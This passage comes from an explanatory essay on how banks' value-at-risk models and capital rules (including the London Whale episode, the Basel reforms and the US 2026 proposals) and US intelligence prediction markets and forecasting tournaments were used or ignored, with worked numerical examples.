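| Expected from a correct model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

The banks had overstated their risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. Individual banks also differed widely from the averages. The Bank of Montreal had few exceptions, but UBS had 25 in its worst quarter, about two in every five trading days.

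In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Under a normal distribution, a daily loss of five standard deviations should happen about once every 14,000 years. The sensible conclusion was that the model assumed the wrong distribution or volatility, and that nobody should have used it to judge how bad the worst days could be.

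Some models were more accurate than the managers who received their results. Samuelson recounts the experience of William Kahn, who directed risk modeling at the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. By Kahn's account, the chief executive trusted market prices over the model's until the company was $50 billion "underwater" in its pricing of mortgage risk. Fannie Mae's problem was closer to that of the intelligence agencies' prediction market, whose forecasts few officials used.

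### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out. By early 2012 its traders in London had built enormous positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Other traders called one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, describes how the office dealt with its risk limits.

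In January 2012 a rise in the office's VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The bank raised the limit temporarily and brought in a new model for the office. At the end of the month, the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not shrunk. The traders then used the extra room under the limit to take more risk.

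The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. JPMorgan's investigation found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the modeler had intended. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended result was 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The error probably halved the volatility in that part of the model.

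In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The positions eventually lost $6.2 billion.

That is 47 times the higher January figure, so the old model was a poor guide to what the office could lose either. VaR estimates the loss on one ordinary bad day, whereas these losses built up over months, in positions so large that the traders could not sell them without pushing the price down. But breaching the limit still gave JPMorgan a warning, and the bank responded by changing the model instead of reducing the positions. The NASA office that received an estimate of 1 in 40 for booster failure had likewise replaced it with a lower one. JPMorgan's staff had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the limit became a problem, so the breach was not the only reason for the change, but it helps explain why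 the bank approved such a poor model so quickly.

### Did banks shade their numbers?

One bank's spreadsheet can't show whether banks in general chose low estimates on purpose, so Begley and colleagues looked for a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce. A bank that is short of capital gains more from reporting a low VaR than a bank with plenty. But an honest bank should expect exceptions on 1 day in 100 however much capital it has. Taking more risk should not change that rate, because the bank should also report a higher VaR.

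They found that when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, against an average of 0.54. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for anything that affected all of them in the same quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the same difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

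To test whether the banks that were losing capital in the crisis simply had worse models, the researchers compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it had less reason to avoid another. A bank with three probably had a model about as good, but it still had a good reason to be careful. Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those below the line averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, and those above it averaged 2.48.

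This comparison is clever, but the yellow group contained only 24 quarterly observations. Exceptions also tend to come in runs, so a bank with five may be in such a run while a bank with three has avoided one. The link with capital is more convincing. It was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain, and after a bank's share price had dropped, when raising capital was harder. When banks had less capital, their reported VaR also responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests they were using their freedom to choose the volatility figure.

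Begley and colleagues estimate, on some simplifying assumptions, that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower reported about 20% too little VaR. For the $100 million portfolio this would reduce the charge from $22.1 million to $17.7 million. Losses would exceed the reported figure on about 3% of days, or eight times a year. With eight exceptions the multiplier is 3.75, and

3.75 × 0.8 × $7.37 million = $22.1 million

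This is exactly the capital charge for an honest bank in the green zone. The higher multiplier therefore ends the saving once the exceptions have occurred, but the bank keeps what it has already saved. It also has about a one-in-nine chance of having four or fewer exceptions in the year and avoiding the penalty. The only remaining deterrent is the trouble of defending its model to a supervisor, which may not be enough to stop a bank that badly needs capital this month.

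Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova later examined the models themselves in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*. They found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. Sizova also found underreporting in a larger dataset than Begley and colleagues had.

For loans, the best evidence comes from Germany. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans from the years when German banks were moving to Basel II. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so a bank might have some loans under its own model and others still under the standard rules. The researchers could therefore compare the two.

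The loans under the banks' models had lower reported probabilities of default, but more of them defaulted. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that the models understated the probability of default by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. An error of that size is enough to lower the charge in the company loan example from $7.4 million to $5.6 million. A general recession can't easily explain the result, because it would also have hit the loans still under the standard rules.

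The banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by their models, as Vig explained to the IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt. The higher rates suggest that loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. Basel II was meant to prevent this by requiring banks to use the same estimates in their own lending decisions, on the theory that nobody would lend based on a number they did not believe. According to the 2022 article, underreporting of risk was greater at banks that gained more from it. Large banks, which could afford the models, needed less capital, and Behn and colleagues found that they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller competitors.

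### Enthusiasts and sceptics

Anette Mikes, a management researcher, spent much of the 2000s studying how banks' risk staff regarded their numbers. Her 2011 article *From counting risk to making risk count* draws on detailed studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. Some risk departments were what she calls quantitative enthusiasts, who thought their models measured risk well enough to guide the bank's decisions. They used the results to divide capital among the bank's businesses and judge how each had performed. Risk staff in other banks were quantitative sceptics, who produced much the same figures but treated them as signs of trends and spent more time discussing scenarios and new dangers with senior managers.

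Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, describe how this worked in several financial firms. At Goldman Sachs, risk managers stopped relying on VaR when losses exceeded it far more often than the model predicted. They turned to daily valuations of the bank's mortgage holdings, on which its accountants, not its traders, had the final say. At Saxon, a pseudonym for a retail bank, the chief risk officer had found a department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant," which wrote up losses after they had happened. Saxon's risk managers came to work with the bank's economists on scenarios of how bad the crisis might become. Like two other firms in the study, Saxon ended up with two groups of risk staff, one to satisfy the regulators and another to work alongside the people making the deals.

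Kaplan and Mikes chose organizations whose risk management had lasted at least five years and had the support of top management, so their cases are weak evidence of how common such departments are. They also quote the finance professor René Stulz, who warned that once risk managers leave established models behind, their work "becomes easily embroiled in intra-firm politics." JPMorgan's experience in 2012 suggests that this can also happen when risk managers use a model.

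Supervisors have a more awkward problem, because a number can be binding in a regulation but only advisory inside the bank that produces it. Goldman's risk managers could set VaR aside within days, while supervisors had to negotiate for years to remove it from their formula.

### Supervisors take back some of the freedom

The committee's first fix, in 2009, was to add a second charge based on "stressed VaR," which a bank calculates as if markets were behaving as they did in a very bad year. If the $100 million portfolio had a volatility of 3% in such a year, the stressed charge would be about $66 million, three times the ordinary one, and the total would rise from $22 million to $88 million. This dealt with the slow reaction of models after a long calm, but stressed VaR, like ordinary VaR, ignores the size of losses beyond it.

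A trader can exploit that weakness without changing the model. Suppose a contract earns a small fee on most days but loses $50 million on 1 day in 200. The chance of a loss on any day is 0.5%, so the contract's 99% VaR is zero.

In 2016 the committee decided to replace VaR in the capital charge with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. For the worst 2.5% of days,

Expected shortfall = average of the losses in the worst 2.5% of outcomes

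Consider the five worst losses of two portfolios over 200 days, in millions of dollars:

| | Five worst losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Portfolio B | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 40 | 2.4 | 9.8 |

The two portfolios have the same VaR because each lost more than $2.4 million on exactly two days, but expected shortfall is four times as high for Portfolio B. If losses follow a normal distribution, the new measure is almost the same as the old one, since the average of the worst 2.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and the old VaR was 2.33. The committee apparently wanted to keep the charge for ordinary portfolios about the same and raise it for those with rare, very large losses.

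Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR because it averages rare losses, and so depends on a few days that may not have happened yet. Supervisors therefore still test a bank's model by counting exceptions to VaR, which are a plain yes or no each day. The new standard also makes banks allow more time for selling positions that few people want to buy, which would have mattered for the London Whale's positions. Under the square-root rule, a position that takes 60 days to sell counts √6, or about 2.4, times as much as one that takes ten.

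In December 2017 the committee went further and ended internal models for operational risk. Banks' methods had differed so much that their results weren't comparable. The replacement formula depends mainly on the size of a bank's business and, unless its country opts out, on the bank's past losses.

For other risks, the committee still allowed models but limited how far they could lower a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which supervisors base its capital requirement. Once the rule is fully in force, that total cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard methods give. If the standard methods give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to count $72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

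The floor limits how much a bank can profit from dishonest estimates, because a bank already at the floor gains nothing from lowering its estimates further. Such a bank also gains nothing from making its loans safer in ways that only the model measures, since the floor limits the effect of honest estimates too.

### Haldane's dog

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, wanted supervisors to give up much more. In a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee*, he observed that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of motion, just by running so that its angle of view stays roughly constant. Bank regulation had instead become more complex, growing from 30 pages in the 1988 agreement to 347 in Basel II and 616 in its successor.

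Haldane's argument is partly statistical. A model with many parameters needs a lot of data, and with too little it will fit past accidents that do not recur. Financial crises are rare, so a crude rule may predict better. He and Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio in 2006 (capital divided by total assets) distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets did. He also thought that complicated rules encourage banks to look for ways around them. Behn and colleagues likewise concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for stability.

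Banks get around simple rules too. If $100 of government bonds and $100 of risky loans need the same capital, a bank has a reason to prefer the loans, which pay more. The simple 1988 agreement required no capital for promises to lend that lasted a year or less, so banks offered companies 364-day promises. Lehman Brothers made its leverage look lower by moving up to $50 billion of assets off its books for a few days at the ends of quarters in 2007 and 2008.

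Regulators are still dealing with this kind of behavior. The biggest banks face an extra capital requirement that depends on indicators such as their size. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would average some of these indicators over the year, because banks have a reason to shrink temporarily at year-end.

Haldane still seems right that gaming a leverage ratio is easier to detect than gaming a risk model. An auditor can find $50 billion that disappears from a balance sheet every three months, and a supervisor who averages the ratio over the year removes most of the benefit. Finding one slightly understated volatility among thousands of model inputs is much harder. But his evidence comes from a period when large banks in most countries faced a risk-based requirement and no leverage requirement, so they had reason to game only the risk-based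 ratio. If leverage had been the binding rule, it might not have predicted failures so well. Using both rules avoids depending on either one, because the leverage limit constrains a bank that understates the risk of its loans, and the risk-based requirement constrains a bank that holds too many risky ones.

### The American proposals of 2026

The United States has long had its own backstop against low estimates. The largest banks calculate their risk-based capital twice, once with standard methods and once with their own models, and the stricter result applies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A bank's model can therefore raise its requirement but cannot lower it below the standard one.

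In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed to end this double calculation. The largest banks, mostly those with $700 billion or more in assets, would have a single set of requirements, which would no longer use the banks' own models for credit and operational risk. Loans would instead have fixed weights based on facts such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, and the charge for operational risk would depend on the volume of business.

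The agencies would keep models only for trading and related market risks, with expected shortfall in place of VaR. A bank would need its supervisor's approval, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) adds that the models would have to be robust enough at each trading desk. Keeping only these models makes sense because they are the easiest to check. Supervisors can compare a trading model with actual results every day. They can check a loan model only as defaults come in over the years, and they can almost never check a model of the worst operational loss in 1,000 years.

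However, the US agencies would trust those models more than the Basel Committee does. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the proposal rejects the floor under model results for market risk, and mentions the risk that other countries will relax their own rules in response. If Begley and colleagues are right, banks would gain most from the missing floor in a crisis, when capital is scarce.

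Standard formulas have their own problems. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, doubts that regulators can measure operational risk accurately with "a complex, standardized formula." National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that he asked for comments on a simpler approach. Fixed weights for loans also don't reflect what a bank knows about a borrower beyond the formula's inputs.

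Taking models away from banks does not necessarily raise their capital requirements. A 2023 version of the American proposal would also have ended models for credit and operational risk, and regulators expected it to raise requirements for the affected banks by 16%. A 2024 revision cut the increase to 9% for the biggest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The OCC (2026), the third agency, estimates that the 2026 proposals would modestly reduce requirements for large banks. Banks had once fought for models because models lowered their capital requirements. They can accept standard formulas if regulators set the weights low enough, and they can lobby over those weights in a way they cannot over measured volatility. Large banks were still asking for changes to the proposal when the consultation closed in June, according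 to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026, that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

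## 2001–2026: Intelligence agencies fund accurate forecasts and rarely use them

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They had no daily record of results to check their judgments against, as bank supervisors had for trading models. The United States invaded the next year, and inspectors found no stockpiles. According to the National Intelligence University, a government college for intelligence officers, the 2002 estimate was one of several that included confidence levels without explaining them.

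Percentages would probably not have prevented the mistake, because analysts sure enough to write "high confidence" would have chosen high numbers too. But if the agencies had scored their forecasts for years, officials could have known how often "high confidence" judgments were wrong.

In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of intelligence reports, including of how well analysts expressed uncertainty. A directive known as ICD 203 put this into practice in 2007, but in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) found no discussion of probabilities in that version. The percentages came in a new edition, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), half a century after Kent's table. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.) An analyst who expresses a likelihood must now use one of these terms:

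| Permitted terms | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence, so an analyst with excellent sources in both parties can be highly confident that an election is a toss-up.

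The table is officially binding, but a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used it. Analysts often wrote "likely" or "unlikely" without weighing the seven grades. The former analyst proposes four broader grades, arguing that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points.

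The directive also requires agencies to review their reports for accuracy and other qualities, but not to score forecasts against what happened. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the agencies resist such scoring and prefer critical reviews. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told a National Academies meeting that without a numerical measure of accuracy, the agencies can't judge whether new tools and training help.

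### From a public market to a secret one

In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a Policy Analysis Market where people could trade contracts on political and military events in the Middle East. Senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the government cancelled it a day after its announcement, as Mandel recounts in *Too soon to tell* (2019).

One worry about prediction markets was that people with inside knowledge would profit from them, and this has since become a practical problem on commercial markets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes such trading as rampant, and the Project On Government Oversight's *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* warns that the profit motive could compromise military operations. Trading by people who know something also makes a market's price informative, and on a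 public market the enemy can see that price too.

In 2010, ODNI and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research arm, launched a classified market called the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. It avoided both problems because traders could win only points and outsiders could not see its prices.

If an event is priced at 60%, a trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain by buying, which raises the price, and one who puts it at 40% expects to gain by selling, which lowers it. Traders who are often right accumulate points, which let them move later prices further. The 4,300 participants averaged about 44 forecasts each, but only several hundred took part regularly.

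### The tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA also ran a public forecasting tournament under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program. It chose five university and industry teams, according to the political science site Good Authority. Horowitz wrote at the time that the teams were given 100 to 150 questions a year. Thousands of amateurs made the forecasts. In a 2015 talk, *Superforecasting*, Tetlock said that senior intelligence officials had opposed the project and younger staff had pushed it through.

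The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its forecasters stated probabilities directly instead of trading. The project trained them to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events had happened, and put some of them in teams. It then gave more weight to the most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters.

The project's statisticians also found that the average of a crowd's forecasts tends to be too cautious. In simplified form, their method combines the forecasters' odds, O₁ to Oₙ, using weights w that add up to 1, and then raises the result to a power a greater than 1:

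Crowd odds = (O₁^w₁ × O₂^w₂ × … × Oₙ^wₙ)^a

Suppose two ordinary forecasters estimate 60% and 70%, or odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. A superforecaster estimates 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and gets as much weight as the other two combined.

1.5^0.25 × 2.33^0.25 × 4^0.5 = 2.74, or a probability of 73%

With a = 2, the crowd's odds become 2.74² = 7.5, or a probability of 88%

The final figure is higher than any individual's forecast. This makes sense if each forecaster knows something the others don't, since all three would presumably be more confident if they pooled their evidence. If they have all read the same newspaper article, the adjustment only exaggerates the evidence in that article. The CIA's Bayesian method had the same weakness. The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of questions with known answers, so it could check for this problem by choosing the value of a to fit past results.

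Ciocca and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project beat the agencies' own classified prediction market by 25–30%. The figure comes from an interview with Tetlock, who co-led the project and so had an interest in the result, but IARPA at least set the questions and scored the forecasts in the tournament.

### Was the market better than the reports?

The tournament compared crowds with other crowds. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* tested whether the classified market beat ordinary analysis, for which Stastny and Lehner (2018) had to turn verbal judgments into numbers. They took 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014, each the consensus of experts from several agencies, and turned 99 of the reports' forecasts into questions for the market. In an invented example, a warning of widespread fighting between two groups became a question about whether,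 before a certain date, a clash would kill at least 100 people within a week.

Five experienced analysts who didn't take part in the market read the reports and estimated the probability each one implied. For most questions, only two or three of them gave estimates. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with the market's probability on the same day. The market's forecasts were off by 0.302 on average and the reports' by 0.416, where 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50% is off by 0.5.

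The market had fresher news, because its questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. The lead was smaller after long delays, and when the readers adjusted a report's forecast for current events, the average error fell only to 0.394.

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defense research agency, reanalyzed the data and objected that the study had mainly measured the five readers. They had also given their own forecasts, before and after reading each report, and Mandel calculated Brier scores for these (lower is better):

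| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The market | 0.188 |
| The readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| The readers' own, after reading it | 0.150 |
| What the readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |

Analysts working alone had done as well as the market, and perhaps slightly better after reading the reports, though that difference could be due to chance. Their interpretations of a report also correlated strongly with their existing beliefs. Mandel concluded that it was too soon to say which method was more accurate, and proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, some using numbers and others using the seven official terms.

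Stastny and Lehner had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that it was fair to judge analysts on the words they normally write. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates of what a report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. A report that one expert reads as 20% and another as 70% has failed as a forecast, whatever the analysts believed. This is evidence that the wording was unclear, but it doesn't show that the analysts' judgment was poor or that a crowd is needed. Asking each analyst for a number might have produced much of the improvement.

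The market's absolute accuracy was also modest. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so giving every event a 0% chance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly level with the market's. (The comparison is approximate because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader.) But those forecasts would never have warned anybody of anything, whereas all six events that the market rated above 80% did happen.

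### The cost of rounding

The tournament provides better evidence that numbers contain useful detail. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts to coarser grades, including those in the official table. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even when the researchers set aside extreme probabilities and short-term questions. The former analyst who wanted four grades instead of seven therefore seems to have underestimated how finely people can forecast, at least on average over many questions.

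A forecaster who believes p but reports q worsens her expected Brier score by

(p − q)²

If an analyst believes 80%, writes "likely," and her reader takes the middle of the range, 67.5%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.125², or about 0.016. That is about a quarter of the 0.064 gap between the market and the reports in Mandel's table. The lost precision matters more to people who use the reports to judge rare disasters. "Remote" covers both 1% and 5%, and mistaking one for the other worsens the expected score by at most 0.0016, but an official deciding how much to spend on preventing an attack might reasonably spend five times as much at the higher figure.

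Many people have also feared that exact numbers would make officials overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the poorer forecasters. These results support giving officials numbers while training the analysts who produce them.

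### Twenty-five interviews

None of this explains why so few reports cited the market. Samotin and colleagues put that question to 25 people from the State Department, the Pentagon, Congress, the National Security Council and various intelligence agencies. Their roles ranged from regional analyst to national security advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the answers under five explanations they had chosen beforehand, and one answer could count toward several:

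| Explanation | Interviewees who gave it | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using forecasts; no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Officials don't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about efficacy | 12 (48%) | People don't know the platforms' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
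| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

The bureaucratic problem began among senior officials. IARPA needed a "transition partner," an agency that would take over the market once the research was done. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the most senior joint estimates, took it on and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside the agency's research mission. One interviewee said that responsibility was spread so widely that no one took it.

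Lower in the hierarchy, the prediction market threatened people's status because it ignored rank. It could also create a record of who had been wrong, which one interviewee thought would worry mid-level officials. An analyst who never used the platforms recalled thinking of their participants as bored people without real jobs.

Most interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought a powerful "champion" could fix it. If a senior official asked for the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to supply it. This is plausible, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had champions for its use of percentages in the 1970s, and the practice faded after they left. A champion can start a method, but keeping it going takes a budget and an office responsible for running it, and the market had neither after 2020.

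The study's percentages deserve some caution. They come mostly from answers to a question about how to make future forecasting programs permanent, which isn't quite the same as asking why this one failed. An answer counted toward an explanation if even one of the three researchers thought it was related. The researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and all three had published with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project. The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is too large to be chance, but the first explanation led the third by only three people. People who had barely used the platforms were also unlikely to complain that the platforms were hard to use.

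Fifteen of the 25 interviewees favored requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One argued that this would stop people from cherry-picking as a report moved up the hierarchy. Opponents feared that analysts would comply only as a formality, or resent the tool and undermine it. The proposed requirement resembles the approach of American nuclear regulators, who didn't base decisions on risk assessment numbers alone but didn't let anyone quietly omit them. Token compliance is a real danger, but analysts who have to explain why the crowd is wrong must at least look at its forecast.

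### Does it matter whether the chance is 20% or 40%?

One interviewee made a more basic objection, that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Simple decision theory shows when this is right. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. It is worth taking if the probability is above

p* = C / L

If evacuating an embassy costs the equivalent of $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm in an attack, the threshold p* is 5%, meaning the ambassador should evacuate if the probability of an attack is above that. The decision is the same at 20% and 40%, so a forecast that distinguishes between them doesn't help. If the evacuation costs $60 million, p* is 30%, and the ambassador should evacuate at 40% but not at 20%. In many real cases, officials can't measure the costs and benefits in the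 same units, or their options depend more on allies and domestic politics than on the probabilities.

The objection is weaker as a reason not to produce the numbers at all. Analysts rarely know each reader's p*, and the same report may go to one official considering a cheap precaution and another considering an expensive one. A rise from 20% to 40% over a month is also a warning, and the word "unlikely" would hide it because its official range includes both figures.

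Another interviewee thought the platforms asked about "things that can be measured" instead of what policymakers needed to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo for the administration that took office in 2025, supports crowd forecasting but acknowledges that the tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. It recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

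A probability alone also gives an official little to discuss. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers sometimes moved their forecast in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. This happened in 37 cases, and in 32 of them the new forecast was more accurate, so the readers had apparently learned something from the report's account of causes even where its conclusion was wrong. *Limits of Prediction* (2019), an essay in the CIA's journal, asks analysts to be more modest and to teach policymakers what forecasting can't do. A published track record would be a good way to teach them.

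Ciocca and colleagues, apparently drawing on the same interviews, found that most of the officials they asked would prefer percentages to words, which doesn't suggest a dislike of numbers as such. One wanted the percentages rounded to the nearest 5 to avoid overstating their precision.

### Canada and Britain

Ordinary analysts can use numbers without a market or a tournament, as those in one division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat did. The division's director, Alan Barnes, had analysts attach probabilities to their forecasts, and he and Mandel later compared 1,514 of those forecasts with what happened.

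They measured calibration with an index that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group of forecasts, giving larger groups more weight. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.016. In Stastny and Lehner's study, the American market scored 0.047 and the reports 0.097. Their square roots give typical gaps of about 13, 22 and 31 percentage points. The comparison doesn't prove that Canadian analysts are better, because the questions were different and Stastny and Lehner thought theirs were unusually hard, but it makes it difficult to argue that analysts' percentages are meaningless.

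When the Canadian analysts erred, they were usually underconfident. An analyst might say 75%, for example, about events that happen 90% of the time. They were more underconfident in forecasts that mattered more to policy, and Mandel suggests this may be because they feared being held accountable. Kent had suspected the same motive behind his colleagues' vague words. Using numbers didn't remove that motive, but it let the researchers measure its effect, and someone who knows that a unit's 75% usually means 90% can correct for it.

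In April 2020 the British government opened a crowd-forecasting site called Cosmic Bazaar, where civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies answer questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. Ciocca and colleagues cited the site in 2022 as proof that a government could make such a platform work. But the American market also attracted plenty of forecasts, so citations in British intelligence reports or changed decisions would be better evidence of success.

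### What remains in 2026

Of the 14 American forecasting programs that Ciocca and colleagues list, 11 had ended by 2022. Many were temporary research projects, so their ending alone doesn't show that agencies rejected them. Ciocca and colleagues blame what officials call the "valley of death", the gap between building a working prototype and finding an agency willing to pay for it. The Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA started in 1994, was still running in 2022. It uses statistical models of whole countries, so no analyst has to put a personal forecast on record.

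The National Intelligence Council announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again. Ciocca and colleagues list its new platform as INFER, a public site that grew out of a Georgetown University project. The University of Maryland ran INFER until it moved to the research organization RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions.

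The forecasting site has since closed, and RAND keeps only an archive. Its 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts, slightly more than the classified market received, and wrote 183,752 explanations of their reasoning. Those explanations should have helped address the complaint that a crowd gives officials only a number.

The American agencies are left with the table of seven verbal grades, which is still in force. Analysts must now study it every year. Outside experts continue to recommend forecasting. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023), Stratman, Patel and Scannell urged the agencies to adopt a large forecasting platform, and the Federation of American Scientists asked ODNI that year to resume its work on the method. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (May 2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro made a more cautious case to the agencies,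 presenting forecasting as an addition to the methods analysts already use.

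## Which organizational explanations fit the cases

American intelligence agencies paid for forecasts that few officials read, while banks relied on their risk models so heavily that supervisors had to limit them. Several organizational theories could explain one or the other. A simpler explanation may be that people often rejected the numbers because the numbers weren't good enough.

### Blame

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a game of "accountability ping-pong." Critics attacked American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before September 11, 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence about Iraq's weapons. An agency can answer such criticism by warning more often or less often, without getting any better at telling real dangers from false ones.

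Suppose analysts give every country a score for signs of an approaching coup. The scores of stable countries form a bell curve, and those of unstable countries form another, centered one standard deviation higher. The score at which the agency issues a warning then determines both kinds of error:

| Score needed for a warning | Unstable countries that get one | Stable countries that get a false alarm |
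|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 7% |
| Halfway between the curves | 69% | 31% |
| Low | 93% | 69% |

After a surprise attack, critics push the agency toward the bottom row, and after a false alarm they push it back toward the top. Better analysis would move the curves for stable and unstable countries further apart. If they were two standard deviations apart, a warning threshold halfway between them would catch 84% of the unstable countries and falsely flag only 16% of the stable ones. The agency would have to score its probabilities against outcomes to know whether the curves had moved apart.

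Tetlock and Mellers think it is sensible for analysts who expect arbitrary blame to stay vague. A single percentage is hard to prove wrong, but a series of them forms a track record that can be checked. People also tend to judge a forecast by what happened next, however reasonable it was at the time. Politicians, too, have a reason to leave things as they are. If analysts supplied only probabilities, politicians would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one attack, and few want to state that number.

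Fear of blame fits the case of Kent's colleagues at the CIA, and it may explain why Canadian analysts were most underconfident when a forecast mattered most. It doesn't fit the shuttle program, where managers readily endorsed an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000.

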